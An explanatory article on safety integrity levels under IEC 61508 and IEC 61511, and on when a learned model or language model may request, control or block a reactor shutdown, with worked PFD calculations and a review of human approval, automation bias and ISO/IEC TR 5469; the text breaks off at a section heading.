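# When may an AI model trigger a physical safety action? Safety integrity levels, evidence and the safety floor

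## What does a safety integrity level require, and what can hold one?

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with equipment that automatically detects a dangerous condition and responds physically, for example by closing a valve, applying a brake or cutting the power to a motor. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the main international standard, IEC 61508, which applies in any industry where this equipment uses electrical, electronic or programmable parts. Several industries have their own standards that build on it, such as IEC 61511 for process plants (refineries, chemical works) and IEC 62061 for machinery. Under IEC 61508, each protective action has a reliability grade called a safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 (least reliable) to SIL 4 (most reliable).

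Engineers developed these rules for relays, pressure transmitters and conventional software. A learned model, which is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data (such as a neural network or large language model), can read the same instruments and send commands to the same valves. Whether such a model may start, change or block a protective action depends first on what a SIL requires and what can have one.

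### A shutdown loop

Engineers call the reactor, machine or vehicle that needs protection the *equipment under control*. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, such as gas under pressure in a vessel, and the *hazardous event* is what the protection has to prevent, here the vessel bursting. A *safety function* is an action that brings the equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, to protect against one specific hazardous event. This follows the IEC definition, which Egawa and Mariani (2022) reproduce in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*. Because each function addresses one specific hazardous event, protection against overpressure and protection against overheating are two functions, each with its own grade, even if both close the same valve.

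A *safe state* is a condition of the equipment in which the hazard is absent or tolerable, such as feed shut off or a train at rest. The first edition of IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003) notes that some processes are safe only under continuous control, and that a plant may have to pass through several intermediate states before it reaches the final safe state.

*AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) uses a pressure vessel to show the usual arrangement. Instruments measure the pressure. A programmable controller, the *logic solver*, compares the readings with a fixed trip point. If the pressure is too high, the controller sends a signal to a shutdown valve, the *final element*, and the valve moves. The arrangement works only if all three stages work.

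The specification of a safety function states what the function must do and how much it must reduce risk. An overview by IEC (2022) gives an example in which valve Y should open in 2 seconds when the pressure in vessel X rises to 2.6 bar, and the function should be SIL 2 with a risk reduction of 150. The action and its timing come from an analysis of the hazards. The SIL and the risk reduction come from a risk assessment, which considers how often the harm would occur and how bad it would be.

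Many safety measures fall outside this scheme. In its basic guide to the standard, IEC (2004) contrasts two ways to protect against an overheating motor. A thermal sensor that cuts the power is functional safety because it has to respond correctly to an input. Better insulation is not, because it protects without having to respond to anything.

### The two reliability scales

A *demand* is an occasion when the equipment needs the safety function. When demands are rare, engineers measure the function's reliability by its average probability of failure on demand (PFD). When demands are frequent or the function works continuously, they use its average frequency of dangerous failure per hour (PFH).

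| SIL | PFD (rare demands) | Risk reduction (1 ÷ PFD) | PFH (frequent or continuous demands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

There are two scales because a protective device can be broken without anyone knowing. A shutdown valve that has stood open for three years may have seized in the second year, and nobody finds out until a demand arrives or someone carries out a *proof test*, a periodic test meant to reveal hidden faults. When demands are rare, the relevant measure is therefore the probability that the valve is stuck when one arrives. When demands come every few minutes, one follows a dangerous failure almost immediately, so accidents become about as frequent as dangerous failures.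 IEC put the boundary between the two scales at roughly one demand a year.

The scale stops at SIL 4 because its lowest figures, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, represent the best that a single, relatively complex system could achieve at the time, according to the definitions part of the current edition of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010). SIL 4 is rare in process plants, and IEC told designers to avoid it where they reasonably could, by changing the process or adding another layer of protection. Road vehicles have a parallel scale, the automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) A to D of ISO 26262, and machinery builders often use the performance levels a to e of ISO 13849.

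### The reactor example

Suppose a chemical reactor has a fault about once in ten years (0.1 times a year) that would burst the vessel if nothing intervened. Its relief valve, a mechanical device that opens under pressure, has a PFD of 0.01. The tolerable frequency of a burst is 5 in a million years, or 0.000005 a year. An automatic shutdown that cuts off the feed has to provide the rest of the required risk reduction.

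With the relief valve alone, the vessel would burst 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year, or once in a thousand years. The automation manufacturer Omron explains in *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* that the highest allowed probability of failure on demand is the tolerable hazard rate divided by the demand rate. Here that is 0.000005 ÷ 0.001 = 0.005, so the shutdown may fail on no more than one demand in 200. This is a risk reduction of 200, which falls in SIL 2 in the table.

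On a real plant the shutdown would normally trip first, at a lower pressure than the relief valve, and would face all 0.1 demands a year. The order doesn't change the result of the multiplication. In either order the shutdown faces less than one demand a year, so PFD is the right measure.

The target in this example is a PFD of 0.005, which falls within the SIL 2 band. A shutdown with a PFD of 0.009 is also in that band, but it would let the vessel burst 9 times in a million years, nearly twice the tolerable figure.

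The multiplication also assumes that the relief valve and the shutdown fail independently. They are allowed to fail together on at most 0.01 × 0.005 of demands, or one in 20,000. IEC asked designers to consider whether the plugging that blocks a relief valve could also block the shutdown system's sensors. Suppose a deposit disabled both on one demand in 1,000. The vessel would then burst at least 0.0001 times a year, twenty times the allowed rate, however good each device looked separately. In a *common-cause failure* like this, one event or mistake defeats two protections that the calculation counted as separate.

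### Where the failures come from

*SIL Calculations* (2024), from the 61508 Association, an industry group, calculates the PFD of a loop much like the reactor's. The loop has three pressure transmitters (two must agree), a logic solver with spare modules, and two valves (either is enough on its own). The loop fails if any stage fails, so its PFD is approximately the sum of the stages' PFDs when these are small. The sensors contribute 0.000236, the logic solver 0.0000019 and the valves 0.00105, for a total of 0.00129, or a risk reduction factor of 777.

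Common-cause failures account for most of the valve pair's PFD. For a single device, PFD is close to λ × T ÷ 2, where λ is the rate of dangerous failures that the device's own diagnostics miss and T is the time between proof tests. The formula divides by 2 because a hidden fault goes undetected for half the interval on average. One valve assembly in the example has a λ of 2.1 per million hours. With a proof test every year (8,760 hours), its PFD is about 0.0092, which is too high for the reactor. If two such valves failed independently, the pair would have a PFD of about 0.0001. But the Association assumes that one failure in ten has a cause that disables both valves, which adds about 0.0009.

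The 61508 Association then repeats the calculation with less optimistic assumptions. If proof tests miss 10% of the hidden faults in the transmitters and 15% of those in the valves, the PFD of the whole loop rises to 0.0034. That would still meet the reactor's limit of 0.005, with about 0.0016 to spare. A learned model that decided when to shut down would sit in the logic stage, which contributes almost nothing to this loop's PFD. If the reactor had this equipment, the model could add failures on at most about 1.6 demands in a thousand, roughly a third of the 5 in a thousand allowed for the function as a whole.

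### Random and systematic failure

All of these numbers describe *random failures*, in which hardware wears out or breaks. A *systematic failure* comes from a human mistake, such as a wrong trip point in the specification, a programming error, or a maintenance procedure that leaves a valve isolated. It recurs whenever the same conditions do, so fitting a new part of the same design does not fix it, and an identical backup fails along with the original.

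In the 1970s designers concentrated on random hardware failure. According to an IEC overview, the growing importance of systematic failure in complex systems led to the idea of a SIL. The overview also reports a study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive of 34 incidents involving control systems. The primary cause was specification in 44% of the incidents, changes after commissioning in 20%, design and implementation in 15%, operation and maintenance in 15%, and installation in 6%. The sample is small and the percentages are rough, but about two thirds of the primary causes were in place before the equipment entered service, and tables of component failure rates would not have included them.

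A good failure rate therefore does not earn a SIL by itself. The designer has to meet two further kinds of requirement.

A safety integrity level can require a minimum *hardware fault tolerance*, the number of dangerous faults a subsystem can have and still act. In the first edition of IEC 61511, sensors and valves needed a tolerance of 0 for SIL 1, 1 for SIL 2 and 2 for SIL 3, and a designer could reduce the required tolerance by one for simple devices with a good record in use. A SIL 2 function with one valve would therefore normally have needed a second, even if the designer had excellent data for the first. IEC explained the rule as a guard against relying on reliability calculations alone, because they depend on many assumptions and on uncertain failure rates. Later editions have revised the text.

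The remaining requirements concern systematic failure and are mostly about how people work. They cover writing and checking the specification, choosing programming methods, independent assessment, and controlling later changes, and they become more rigorous as the SIL rises. IEC acknowledges that nobody can in general quantify the probability of systematic failures, but it allows a designer who has met every requirement to claim the target PFD or PFH for the function. For software, this claim therefore rests largely on the quality of the work that went into it.

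Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) identify a weakness here. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, they object that IEC 61508 attaches a reliability figure to the safety function but does not require anyone to demonstrate that the software achieves its share. They think such demonstrations should be routine, but they know of very few that have satisfied an assessor.

Their objection is stronger for a learned model than for ordinary code. A trained network's parameters do not wear out, so its failures are systematic, apart from faults in the computer that runs it. If it misclassifies a certain pattern of temperatures and pressures, it will misclassify that pattern next time too. A language model that picks its words partly at random may err on one run and not on the next, but the tendency to err is still built in. Evidence of careful programming is also less useful when no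 programmer wrote the decision rule. That leaves mostly testing, and the amount required grows quickly with the SIL.

### Why the grade belongs to the whole function

Ladkin and Littlewood point out that a safety function always includes hardware, because software only calculates values, which then travel to actuators. IEC counts everything from the sensor through the logic and communications to the final actuator as part of the safety-related system, including any critical action by a human operator. The PFD of 0.005 in the reactor example therefore applies to the whole chain and not to the logic solver alone, which can't protect anyone without the other parts.

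Engineers assign the SIL to the function. Software that takes part in a SIL 2 function inherits SIL 2, and so does any other software that cannot be shown to be separable from it. According to Ladkin and Littlewood, the smallest part that inherits the SIL is the smallest part that is demonstrably modular. In conventional code, this can be a short routine. There is no obvious way to divide a neural network into such parts, so the whole network would presumably inherit the SIL. Similarly, when equipment performs several safety functions, IEC applies the requirements of the highest SIL among them to the entire system unless the functions are sufficiently independent.

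Manufacturers nonetheless sell "SIL 2 transmitters" and "SIL 3 controllers". Omron's *What Is Meant By A SILn System, Subsystem Or Component?*, which reproduces IEC's own explanation, states that a SIL is not a property of a component. The label means that the component can support safety functions up to that level, but using it is not enough to achieve that level. A safety function with a "SIL 2 transmitter" does not provide SIL 2 protection if its valve sticks. EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, also treats the label as shorthand and adds that someone must analyse the complete loop before the function has a SIL.

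IEC 61508 uses a separate term, *systematic capability*, for components. It is the degree of confidence that an element's protection against systematic failure is good enough for a given SIL. People confuse systematic capability with SIL often enough that IEC (2026) lists a clarification of the difference among the main changes in the third edition. Voting on that edition closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date, so the 2010 edition is still in use.

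Likewise, "a SIL 2 model" can mean at most a model fit for use in a SIL 2 function with specified sensors and valves and a specified hazardous event. Moving the model to another plant would require a new assessment of its fitness, even if its parameters were unchanged.

### Control and protection

Besides its protection system, a process plant has a *basic process control system*, which reads sensors and moves valves to keep temperature, pressure and flow near their intended values from minute to minute. The standards discourage using this system for safety shutdowns as well, although doing so would be cheaper.

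The main reason to separate protection from control is that control failures cause many of the demands on the protection. If the controller jams the feed valve open, pressure rises and the shutdown must act. If the same controller also runs the shutdown, the same fault disables it. IEC noted that when a shared valve fails, the demand arises immediately and the protection may be unable to respond. A designer who wants to share a device must first show by analysis that the overall risk is acceptable.

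A control system that does not meet the safety standard must generally be separate and independent enough from the safety system that it cannot compromise the protection. Readings may pass between the two. Physical separation is not enough if both systems use similar equipment, because the same cause can make both fail.

IEC 61511 also limits the credit a designer may give to an ordinary control system. The designer may not assume that it causes dangerous failures less often than 10⁻⁵ times an hour. That is about 0.09 times a year, close to the reactor's 0.1, so the example's demand rate is roughly what a designer would have to assume if only the control system could fail. If the control system also serves as a layer of protection, the designer may claim only a risk reduction below 10 for it, which is less than SIL 1.

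Because the control and protection systems are separate, a learned model in the control system needs no SIL, provided that its failures cannot affect the protection system and that the estimate of how often protection will be needed allows for the model's mistakes. If the model is part of the protection system, it must meet the SIL of the function it serves.

### Authority and the safety floor

That choice depends on the model's *authority*, which is what its output may do to the equipment without a further decision by a person or another system. Suppose a model monitors the reactor. It might only display advice to an operator, or it might adjust the feed rate within limits. With more authority, it could close the shutdown valve by itself, and with still more, it could hold the valve open when the ordinary logic would shut it. The same network could be used in all four cases. A false alarm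 would waste a minute of an operator's time if the model only gave advice, but it would stop production if the model could close the valve. If the model could hold the valve open, a mistaken "all clear" could burst the vessel.

The *safety floor* is the minimum protection that stays in force whatever the model outputs. On the reactor, the relief valve and a conventional shutdown loop would form such a floor, as long as the model could not disable them, delay them or change the pressures at which they act.

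## When does a model's recommendation become part of a safety function?

A model's recommendation becomes part of a safety function when the function relies on the recommendation to act, or when the model can stop the function from acting. Even a model outside the function can change the SIL the function needs by making demands on it more frequent.

### Five roles for a model

The table ranks five roles by authority and shows how a wrong output and a missing output would each affect the reactor. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, sorts uses of AI into "usage levels" on a similar principle.

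| Role of the model | Wrong output | Missing output |
|---|---|---|
| Informs an operator | The operator looks for the wrong fault, or believes a false "normal" | The operator has only the ordinary displays and alarms |
| Recommends an action that a person must approve | The operator approves a harmful change, such as more feed | A warning that the operator has come to expect never arrives |
| Controls the feed rate within limits | Pressure rises and the shutdown has to act | The feed stays at its last setting while conditions change |
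| Requests a shutdown | Production stops for no reason | The ordinary trip still acts at its own pressure |
| Delays or blocks a shutdown, or moves its trip point | The feed valve stays open during a real overpressure, leaving only the relief valve | The shutdown acts normally, or waits for a permission that never comes, depending on the design |

More authority does not always mean more danger. A wrong feed command can start an overpressure, whereas a wrong shutdown request usually leaves the reactor safe, even though it overrides the feed controller.

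*OperAItor* (2026) describes a chemical process run by language-model agents that lack the last of these powers. If conditions worsen, the plant first raises an alarm, then activates an interlock (an automatic protective block), and finally stops. An agent can acknowledge the alarm, but doing so does not change the process or clear the interlock.

### Requesting and blocking a shutdown

An engineer can connect the model so that the feed valve closes if either the ordinary trip or the model signals it to close. The function then fails on a real demand only if both miss the demand or the valve sticks. Adding the model therefore cannot raise the PFD, as long as the connection cannot disable the ordinary trip. One false signal a month would cause twelve stoppages a year, which may be expensive but would normally not bring the vessel closer to bursting.

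When a model can block the trip, the valve closes only if the trip activates and the model does not block it. If the model wrongly blocks one real demand in 100, the PFD of the shutdown loop rises from 0.0034 to about 0.0134. The vessel would then burst about 13 times in a million years, against a tolerable 5, so a model that is right on 99% of real demands is not nearly good enough for this role.

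An extra request also adds little protection, because it goes to the same valves. In the 61508 Association's more optimistic calculation, the valves account for 0.00105 of the loop's PFD of 0.00129. Even a perfect model with its own sensors could remove only the remaining 0.00024, unless it also acted early enough to prevent some of the demands.

Moving the trip point can have either effect. Lowering it makes the shutdown happen sooner, as a request would. Raising it delays the shutdown, and if the new trip point is above the pressure that the vessel can withstand, the shutdown offers no protection. A delay also needs its own time limit, so that the valve closes even if the model has crashed.

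People already leave protections bypassed by accident. *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026) reports that operators of a particle accelerator bypass alarms to suit the current experiment and have to remember which ones they have bypassed. One operator remembered a bypass only after noticing an irregularity in the system. Such a mistake can cause a minor delay or, at worst, the loss of the beam. For industrial plants, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) expects procedures that cover who may authorise an override and how staff record, review and reset it. A model that could block protection would need at least the same controls, and it could create overrides much faster than people could review them.

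However, stopping everything is not always safe. According to HSE, reactions that give off heat may need cooling, stirring or the injection of an inhibitor throughout, and losing any one of these can start a runaway reaction. If the reactor in the example worked this way, its safe state would be with the feed off and the cooling and stirring still on, and a model that cut all the power would create the hazard. The model's request should therefore trigger one specific action that engineers have analysed in advance, such as closing the feed valve.

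Where stopping carries a risk, the designer has to count false requests as a cause of demands. Suppose one unnecessary stop in 100 led to an overpressure. A model that caused twelve such stops a year would add 0.12 demands a year to the original 0.1, more than doubling the rate. The shutdown would then need a PFD of about 0.0023, which the loop, at 0.0034, would not meet.

### How a control model can change the SIL

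Now suppose the model only adjusts the feed rate and has no connection to the shutdown, but its errors raise overpressure demands from 0.1 to 1 a year. With the relief valve alone, the vessel would burst 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 times a year. The highest allowed PFD for the shutdown is now 0.000005 ÷ 0.01 = 0.0005, which is SIL 3. The model still needs no SIL, but its errors have raised the SIL required of the shutdown from 2 to 3.

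In this example, the required PFD is 0.0005 divided by the number of demands a year. It enters the SIL 3 band once demands exceed 0.5 a year, or one every two years. The existing equipment can fall short at a much lower demand rate. The loop with a PFD of 0.0034 is adequate for up to about 0.147 demands a year, so the model may add only 0.047 a year, or roughly one every 21 years. That rate is too low to confirm by watching one reactor for a year or two.

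A better calculation would not be enough to upgrade the shutdown, because even the optimistic PFD of 0.00129 is more than twice the new limit. Testing the equipment three times as often might reduce the calculated PFD to about 0.0004. But SIL 3 also requires more rigorous design work, and under the first edition of IEC 61511 the loop would normally have needed a third valve. At one demand a year, the function is also at the limit of the PFD scale, and the designer would have to use PFH if demands were more frequent.

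A designer can claim almost no credit for a model that controls the reactor better than its predecessor, because they still cannot assume fewer than about 0.09 dangerous control failures a year. HSE classes any control system with a lower claimed rate as safety-related. It also expects evidence for the claimed rate, from experience in a similar application, a reliability analysis or industry data. A newly trained model may have none of this evidence. In the same guidance, which dates from when parts of IEC 61508 were still drafts, HSE calls direct process control by a learning system "novel" and asks for a specific risk assessment.

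The model still counts in this calculation when an operator approves each feed change. A presentation by HSE's laboratory, HSL (2016), defines the basic process control system to include the operator's actions. The limit on the system's claimed failure rate therefore covers the model and operator together. Approval can reduce the number of bad commands that reach the valve, as can a program that checks each command against fixed limits.

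### Does human approval remove the need for a SIL?

In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jens Braband of the train manufacturer Siemens Mobility and Hendrik Schäbe of the testing company TÜV Rheinland set a control system's SIL regardless of the technology inside it. The level depends on the consequences of a fault and on whether anything else reduces the risk. They think a nursing robot or a self-driving car would certainly need a SIL, but an assistance system normally would not if a human can always override it. Every case still needs a hazard and risk analysis, even to establish that no SIL is necessary.

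This works for the reactor as long as the automatic shutdown remains in place and the analysis allows for bad advice that gets past the operator. If the plant replaces the automatic shutdown with a model that detects overpressure and a person who approves the shutdown, human error alone would make the vessel burst too often. HSE puts the probability that an operator fails to take the correct action at 0.1 per demand in a typical well-designed system. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, 0.01 may be achievable. At 0.1, the vessel would burst 100 times in a million years, twenty times the tolerable frequency. At 0.01, it would still burst at twice the tolerable frequency. Both results assume that the model never misses an overpressure and the valves never stick.

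HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats an alarm and the operator's response to it as a low-integrity function if their risk reduction is 10 or less, and as a safety instrumented system under IEC 61511 if it is higher. If a plant claims a risk reduction of 20 for operators who respond to a model's warnings, the model is therefore part of a safety instrumented system. HSE also cites industry guidance that the written response to a safety-related alarm should be "simple, obvious and invariant". A language model that composes new advice for each situation would have trouble meeting those criteria.

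Bridges, Dowell and Massello's *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (2026) sets out when a human response can count as an independent protection layer (IPL). It accepts even a risk reduction of 10 (a probability of failure on demand of 0.1) without further calculation only if the operator has at least 15 minutes to detect the problem, diagnose it and act. The operator must also have explicit criteria and instructions, must not depend on other people in an emergency, and must get feedback that the action is working. Otherwise the plant has to justify the figure by calculation or with data from its own site.

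They usually want the operator to have more than 5 minutes to respond from the control room, and more than 10 if the response requires work out in the plant. They also want the response to take no more than half of the *process safety time*, the time before the harm occurs. If the reactor could burst 8 minutes after the alarm, the operator would have at most 4 minutes, so the response would get no credit under this guideline.

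Independence is harder to achieve when the person who approves the model's actions is also expected to catch mistakes. Bridges and colleagues do not count an operator as protection against an event that the operator's own error started, because the cause of that error, such as fatigue or a faulty instruction, may still be present. Suppose an operator approves a recommendation to increase the feed and the pressure starts to climb. Engineers cannot then count on that operator to notice the mistake and shut down the reactor. If the model also supplies the screen on which the operator checks the pressure, one fault can mislead the operator both when approving the recommendation and when checking its effect.

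Bridges and colleagues see an advantage in human response because a person can recognise a false alarm and avoid an unnecessary shutdown. But the person can also dismiss a real alarm. If someone must approve every shutdown request, the shutdown won't happen when that person refuses or is absent. Approval makes more sense for actions that increase the hazard or weaken the protection, such as raising the feed rate, overriding a trip or restarting after a shutdown.

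### How people respond to automated advice

The figures for operator response describe a trained person reacting to an alarm. Approving a recommendation is a different task, because the person has to notice when plausible advice is wrong. Psychologists call relying too heavily on such advice *automation bias*.

*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 airline pilots in a flight simulator, using a tablet that compared possible airports for an emergency diversion. Each of four groups of eight pilots had a different version of the software. In one scenario, Hamburg airport closed about an hour before landing and the software recommended Hanover, without accounting for the many other aircraft that would also divert there and fill the airport. Six of the eight pilots who received only recommendations chose Hanover without considering the traffic, compared with one of the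 eight who received neither recommendations nor highlighted warnings.

The pilots had no time pressure in this scenario, and the researchers had told them the software considered only what was in its table. But the groups were very small, so the estimated sixfold increase is highly uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 39). The adviser was also a hand-tuned scoring formula, not a learned model, although the pilots could not easily see how it reached its recommendations.

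Other results are more reassuring. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants made an identification and then saw advice from an AI system. Members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the system's advice in 9% of trials, and cadets at the US military academy West Point did so in 3.9%. However, both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice, which would be a problem if the advice was to shut down a reactor.

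The order of events may explain part of the difference from the pilots. According to *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, requiring people to form their own judgement before they see the AI's advice can reduce over-reliance, while richer explanations can increase it even when the explanations are wrong. In the study of pilots, three people in the recommendations-only group initially ignored the advice and reasoned for themselves, and two of them were the ones who thought of the traffic.

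Expertise and effort also affect automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts worked on tasks from their own jobs, which makes the pilot result look unusual. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked labels suggested by an AI system and corrected fewer errors when correcting them took extra work. An approval screen that accepts a recommendation with one click but requires a written reason to reject it could have the same effect.

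The experiment closest to the reactor case is in *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), where 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, handled three faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group received advice from an AI system, and another had the same alarms and on-screen procedures without it. The advice helped people react and recover faster in the two simpler faults, which involved the pressure in a storage tank. It did not significantly improve the outcome in the third, when the reactor was at risk of overheating and many alarms sounded at once. With 21 people in each of these two groups, the study could have missed a modest benefit, but it does not support relying on the advice in the kind of emergency where operators would need it most.

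*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same simulator, proposes that a later version of the system could take over control and ask the operator to approve an automated recovery. The operator's approval would then be the main check on the system's errors, but the operator would already be overloaded.

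None of these studies measured how often plant operators approve dangerous commands on a running process, so they don't give a PFD for human approval. But their results show how much the shutdown's required SIL depends on that rate. Suppose the model recommended ten dangerous feed changes a year, and each one the operator approved caused an overpressure. If operators approved 3.9% of them, the reactor would have about 0.5 demands a year in total, on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3. At 9%, it would have 1 a year, and the shutdown would need SIL 3. At six in eight, it would have 7.6 a year, far beyond the scale for rare demands.

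### The guidance from CISA and its partners

On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Australian Signals Directorate and seven partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. The guidance is voluntary and contains no SIL targets, but it says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can produce plausible but false information.

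The guidance does not define a safety decision in a way that separates requesting a shutdown from blocking one. Read literally, the statement would rule out even a language model's shutdown request that is additional to the ordinary trip and does not interfere with it. The stated reasons apply much more strongly to a model that could block or replace the trip.

For active control, CISA and its partners advise operators to limit what AI does without a person involved, because of safety concerns and delays in the system's response. They also warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI changes the control logic, they suggest safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, and points at which a person must intervene. NSA (2025), one of the partners, lists human involvement in critical decisions among the main measures. But CISA and its partners also list over-reliance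 among the risks of AI, because operators may miss safety information that the AI has missed. They add that false alarms can distract operators and lead to further errors.

In addition to human oversight, the agencies call for mechanisms that return any AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual operation, and for thresholds that trigger the change when the AI's performance or safety falls too low. They also say plants should update their existing safety procedures to cover the new ways an AI system can fail. On the reactor, a conventional controller could take over the feed if the model's commands stopped arriving or left the permitted range. Manual operation is a weaker fallback if operators rarely practise it, and the agencies warn that operators who rely heavily on AI may lose the necessary skills.

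## What do standards and law allow a learned model to do?

The current software part of IEC's main standard, IEC 61508-3:2010, does not prohibit learned models. Its tables list techniques for designing and checking software and grade each one at each SIL, from "highly recommended" to "not recommended". One technique, "artificial intelligence – fault correction", has no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1 and is "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4. The reactor's shutdown needs SIL 2, so this entry could matter there.

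Under IEC's definition, a designer may still use a technique that is "not recommended", but should give the reasons during safety planning and agree on them with the assessor.

### What the entry on AI covers

The entry is in a table on software architecture, among techniques for detecting errors and recovering from them. IEC's description of the technique covers programs that forecast faults, correct them and support maintenance, using rules that engineers might derive directly from the specification. This sounds more like a 1980s expert system than a neural network. On the reactor, such a program might detect drift in one pressure transmitter and correct its reading, but the ordinary logic would still compare the pressure with the trip point.

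Engineers disagree about whether the entry also applies to a model that replaces the ordinary logic. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, from the chip maker Analog Devices, treats it as advice against any use of AI above SIL 1. *AI at work* (2021), a study of technical standards for workplace AI, describes it more narrowly, as a grade for AI functions that correct errors.

The wording favours the narrow reading. The argument for the broad reading is that it would be odd to discourage AI in a supporting role but accept it in the part that decides whether to shut down. However, correcting faults during operation can change how a safety system behaves after its assessment, and a trained network with fixed parameters does not change in that way. IEC could reasonably have objected to AI that corrects faults without meaning to rule on fixed networks.

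The narrow reading doesn't give a designer much freedom, because all the other requirements for software still apply. ISO and IEC review these requirements in an annex to TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). Many software techniques also apply to AI systems, including fault detection, performance testing and control of changes. Coding standards work for the software libraries that run a network but are "very difficult" to apply to the trained model. Formal proof is possible to some extent, but hardly for a whole AI system.

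A neural network can meet some requirements, such as test coverage, without becoming much safer. The IEC highly recommends that tests execute every statement of the program from SIL 2 upwards, and every branch from SIL 3. A simple neural network performs the same multiplications and additions whatever the input, so one test could execute practically every statement, but it would give almost no information about which combinations of temperature and pressure the network misjudges.

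Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, objects more generally that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle "black box" software, whose internal workings nobody can analyse. Statistical testing could in theory fill the gap, but Ladkin calls its use for safety-related software controversial.

### The usage levels in TR 5469

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is the most detailed published attempt to fit AI into this framework. It acknowledges that mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI and that some explicitly forbid it. It then proposes a two-part classification. The *usage level* describes what the AI does, and the *technology class* describes how well engineers can show that the AI has the properties that safety requires.

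The table shows the six usage levels, with a possible example of each from the reactor.

| Usage level | Place of the AI | Example on the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside the safety system, where it can make the function's decisions automatically | A model decides when to close the feed valve |
| A2 | Inside the safety system, but without automatic decisions | A model checks the transmitters for drift |
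| B1 | Only in development, for a function that can make automatic decisions | A model helps to write the trip logic |
| B2 | Only in development, with no automatic decisions by the function | A model helps to write a diagnostic program |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A model controls the feed rate and so changes the number of demands |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A model forecasts sales on a separate computer |

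A model that can block the trip would presumably belong in A1, because its output helps decide whether the valve closes. A model that only makes an additional shutdown request could belong in C, which includes AI that clearly provides extra risk reduction and whose failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable. If the plant relied on that request to reach its target, the model would no longer qualify for level C.

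Levels B1 and B2 are useful because they let a model contribute without running on the plant. If a language model writes the trip logic as conventional code, engineers can read, analyse and test that code before installing it. They still have to consider the mistakes the model could introduce, as they would with any other development tool, but the reactor does not depend on further output from the model.

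### The technology classes and how they combine with the levels

Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing functional safety standards. In class II, existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. In class III, engineers cannot achieve that risk reduction even with additional methods.

One system can contain elements from several classes. The C++ libraries that carry out a neural network's calculations can be in class I, while the deep-learning model is more likely to be in class II or III. ISO and IEC also think a model is easier to justify when it represents a known scientific relationship. A small model that estimated the reactor's pressure from well-understood physics would therefore be easier to justify than a language model that interpreted operators' notes.

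The level and class together lead to one of three outcomes:

| | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels A1 to C | Existing standards can apply | Existing methods plus an "appropriate set of requirements" | No suitable set of properties and methods known in January 2024 |
| Level D | Existing risk reduction concepts apply | Same | Same |

The SIL still comes from the risk assessment, not from the scheme. The additional requirements for a class II model vary with its usage level, so a model that diagnoses a transmitter need not meet the same requirements as one that controls the trip.

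To find these requirements, the designer considers three stages: acquiring data, deriving knowledge from it (which includes training), and producing outputs. At each stage the designer chooses desirable properties, finds methods that address them, and sets criteria for accepting the results. Egawa and Mariani give the example of verifiability, which raises questions such as how to assess the network's performance and when verification is complete. For the reactor, the designer would have to check at the data stage whether the training examples included fast and slow pressure rises, faulty transmitters and unusual chemical mixtures. The acceptance criteria must fit an overall argument that the remaining risk is tolerable. TR 5469 also describes protective architectures, such as a conventional backup or a supervisor that limits the model's commands.

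The example classification allows only offline learning at levels A1 to C, so the model may not keep learning while it runs. ISO and IEC warn that continuous improvement moves a function away from the behaviour engineers tested. Level D permits online learning because the model is separated from the safety function.

TR 5469 puts a class III model at level C in the group with no known suitable methods, which seems to conflict with usual practice. Suppose a language model controls the feed rate and a fully independent, conventional loop performs the shutdown. The designer would usually estimate how many additional demands the model causes and make the shutdown reliable enough to handle them. This can be reconciled with TR 5469 if the designer assumes a pessimistic demand rate or limits the model's commands with conventional equipment, rather than relying on the model to keep the rate low.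 A low demand rate based only on confidence in the model would have no accepted support.

### Criticism of the classification

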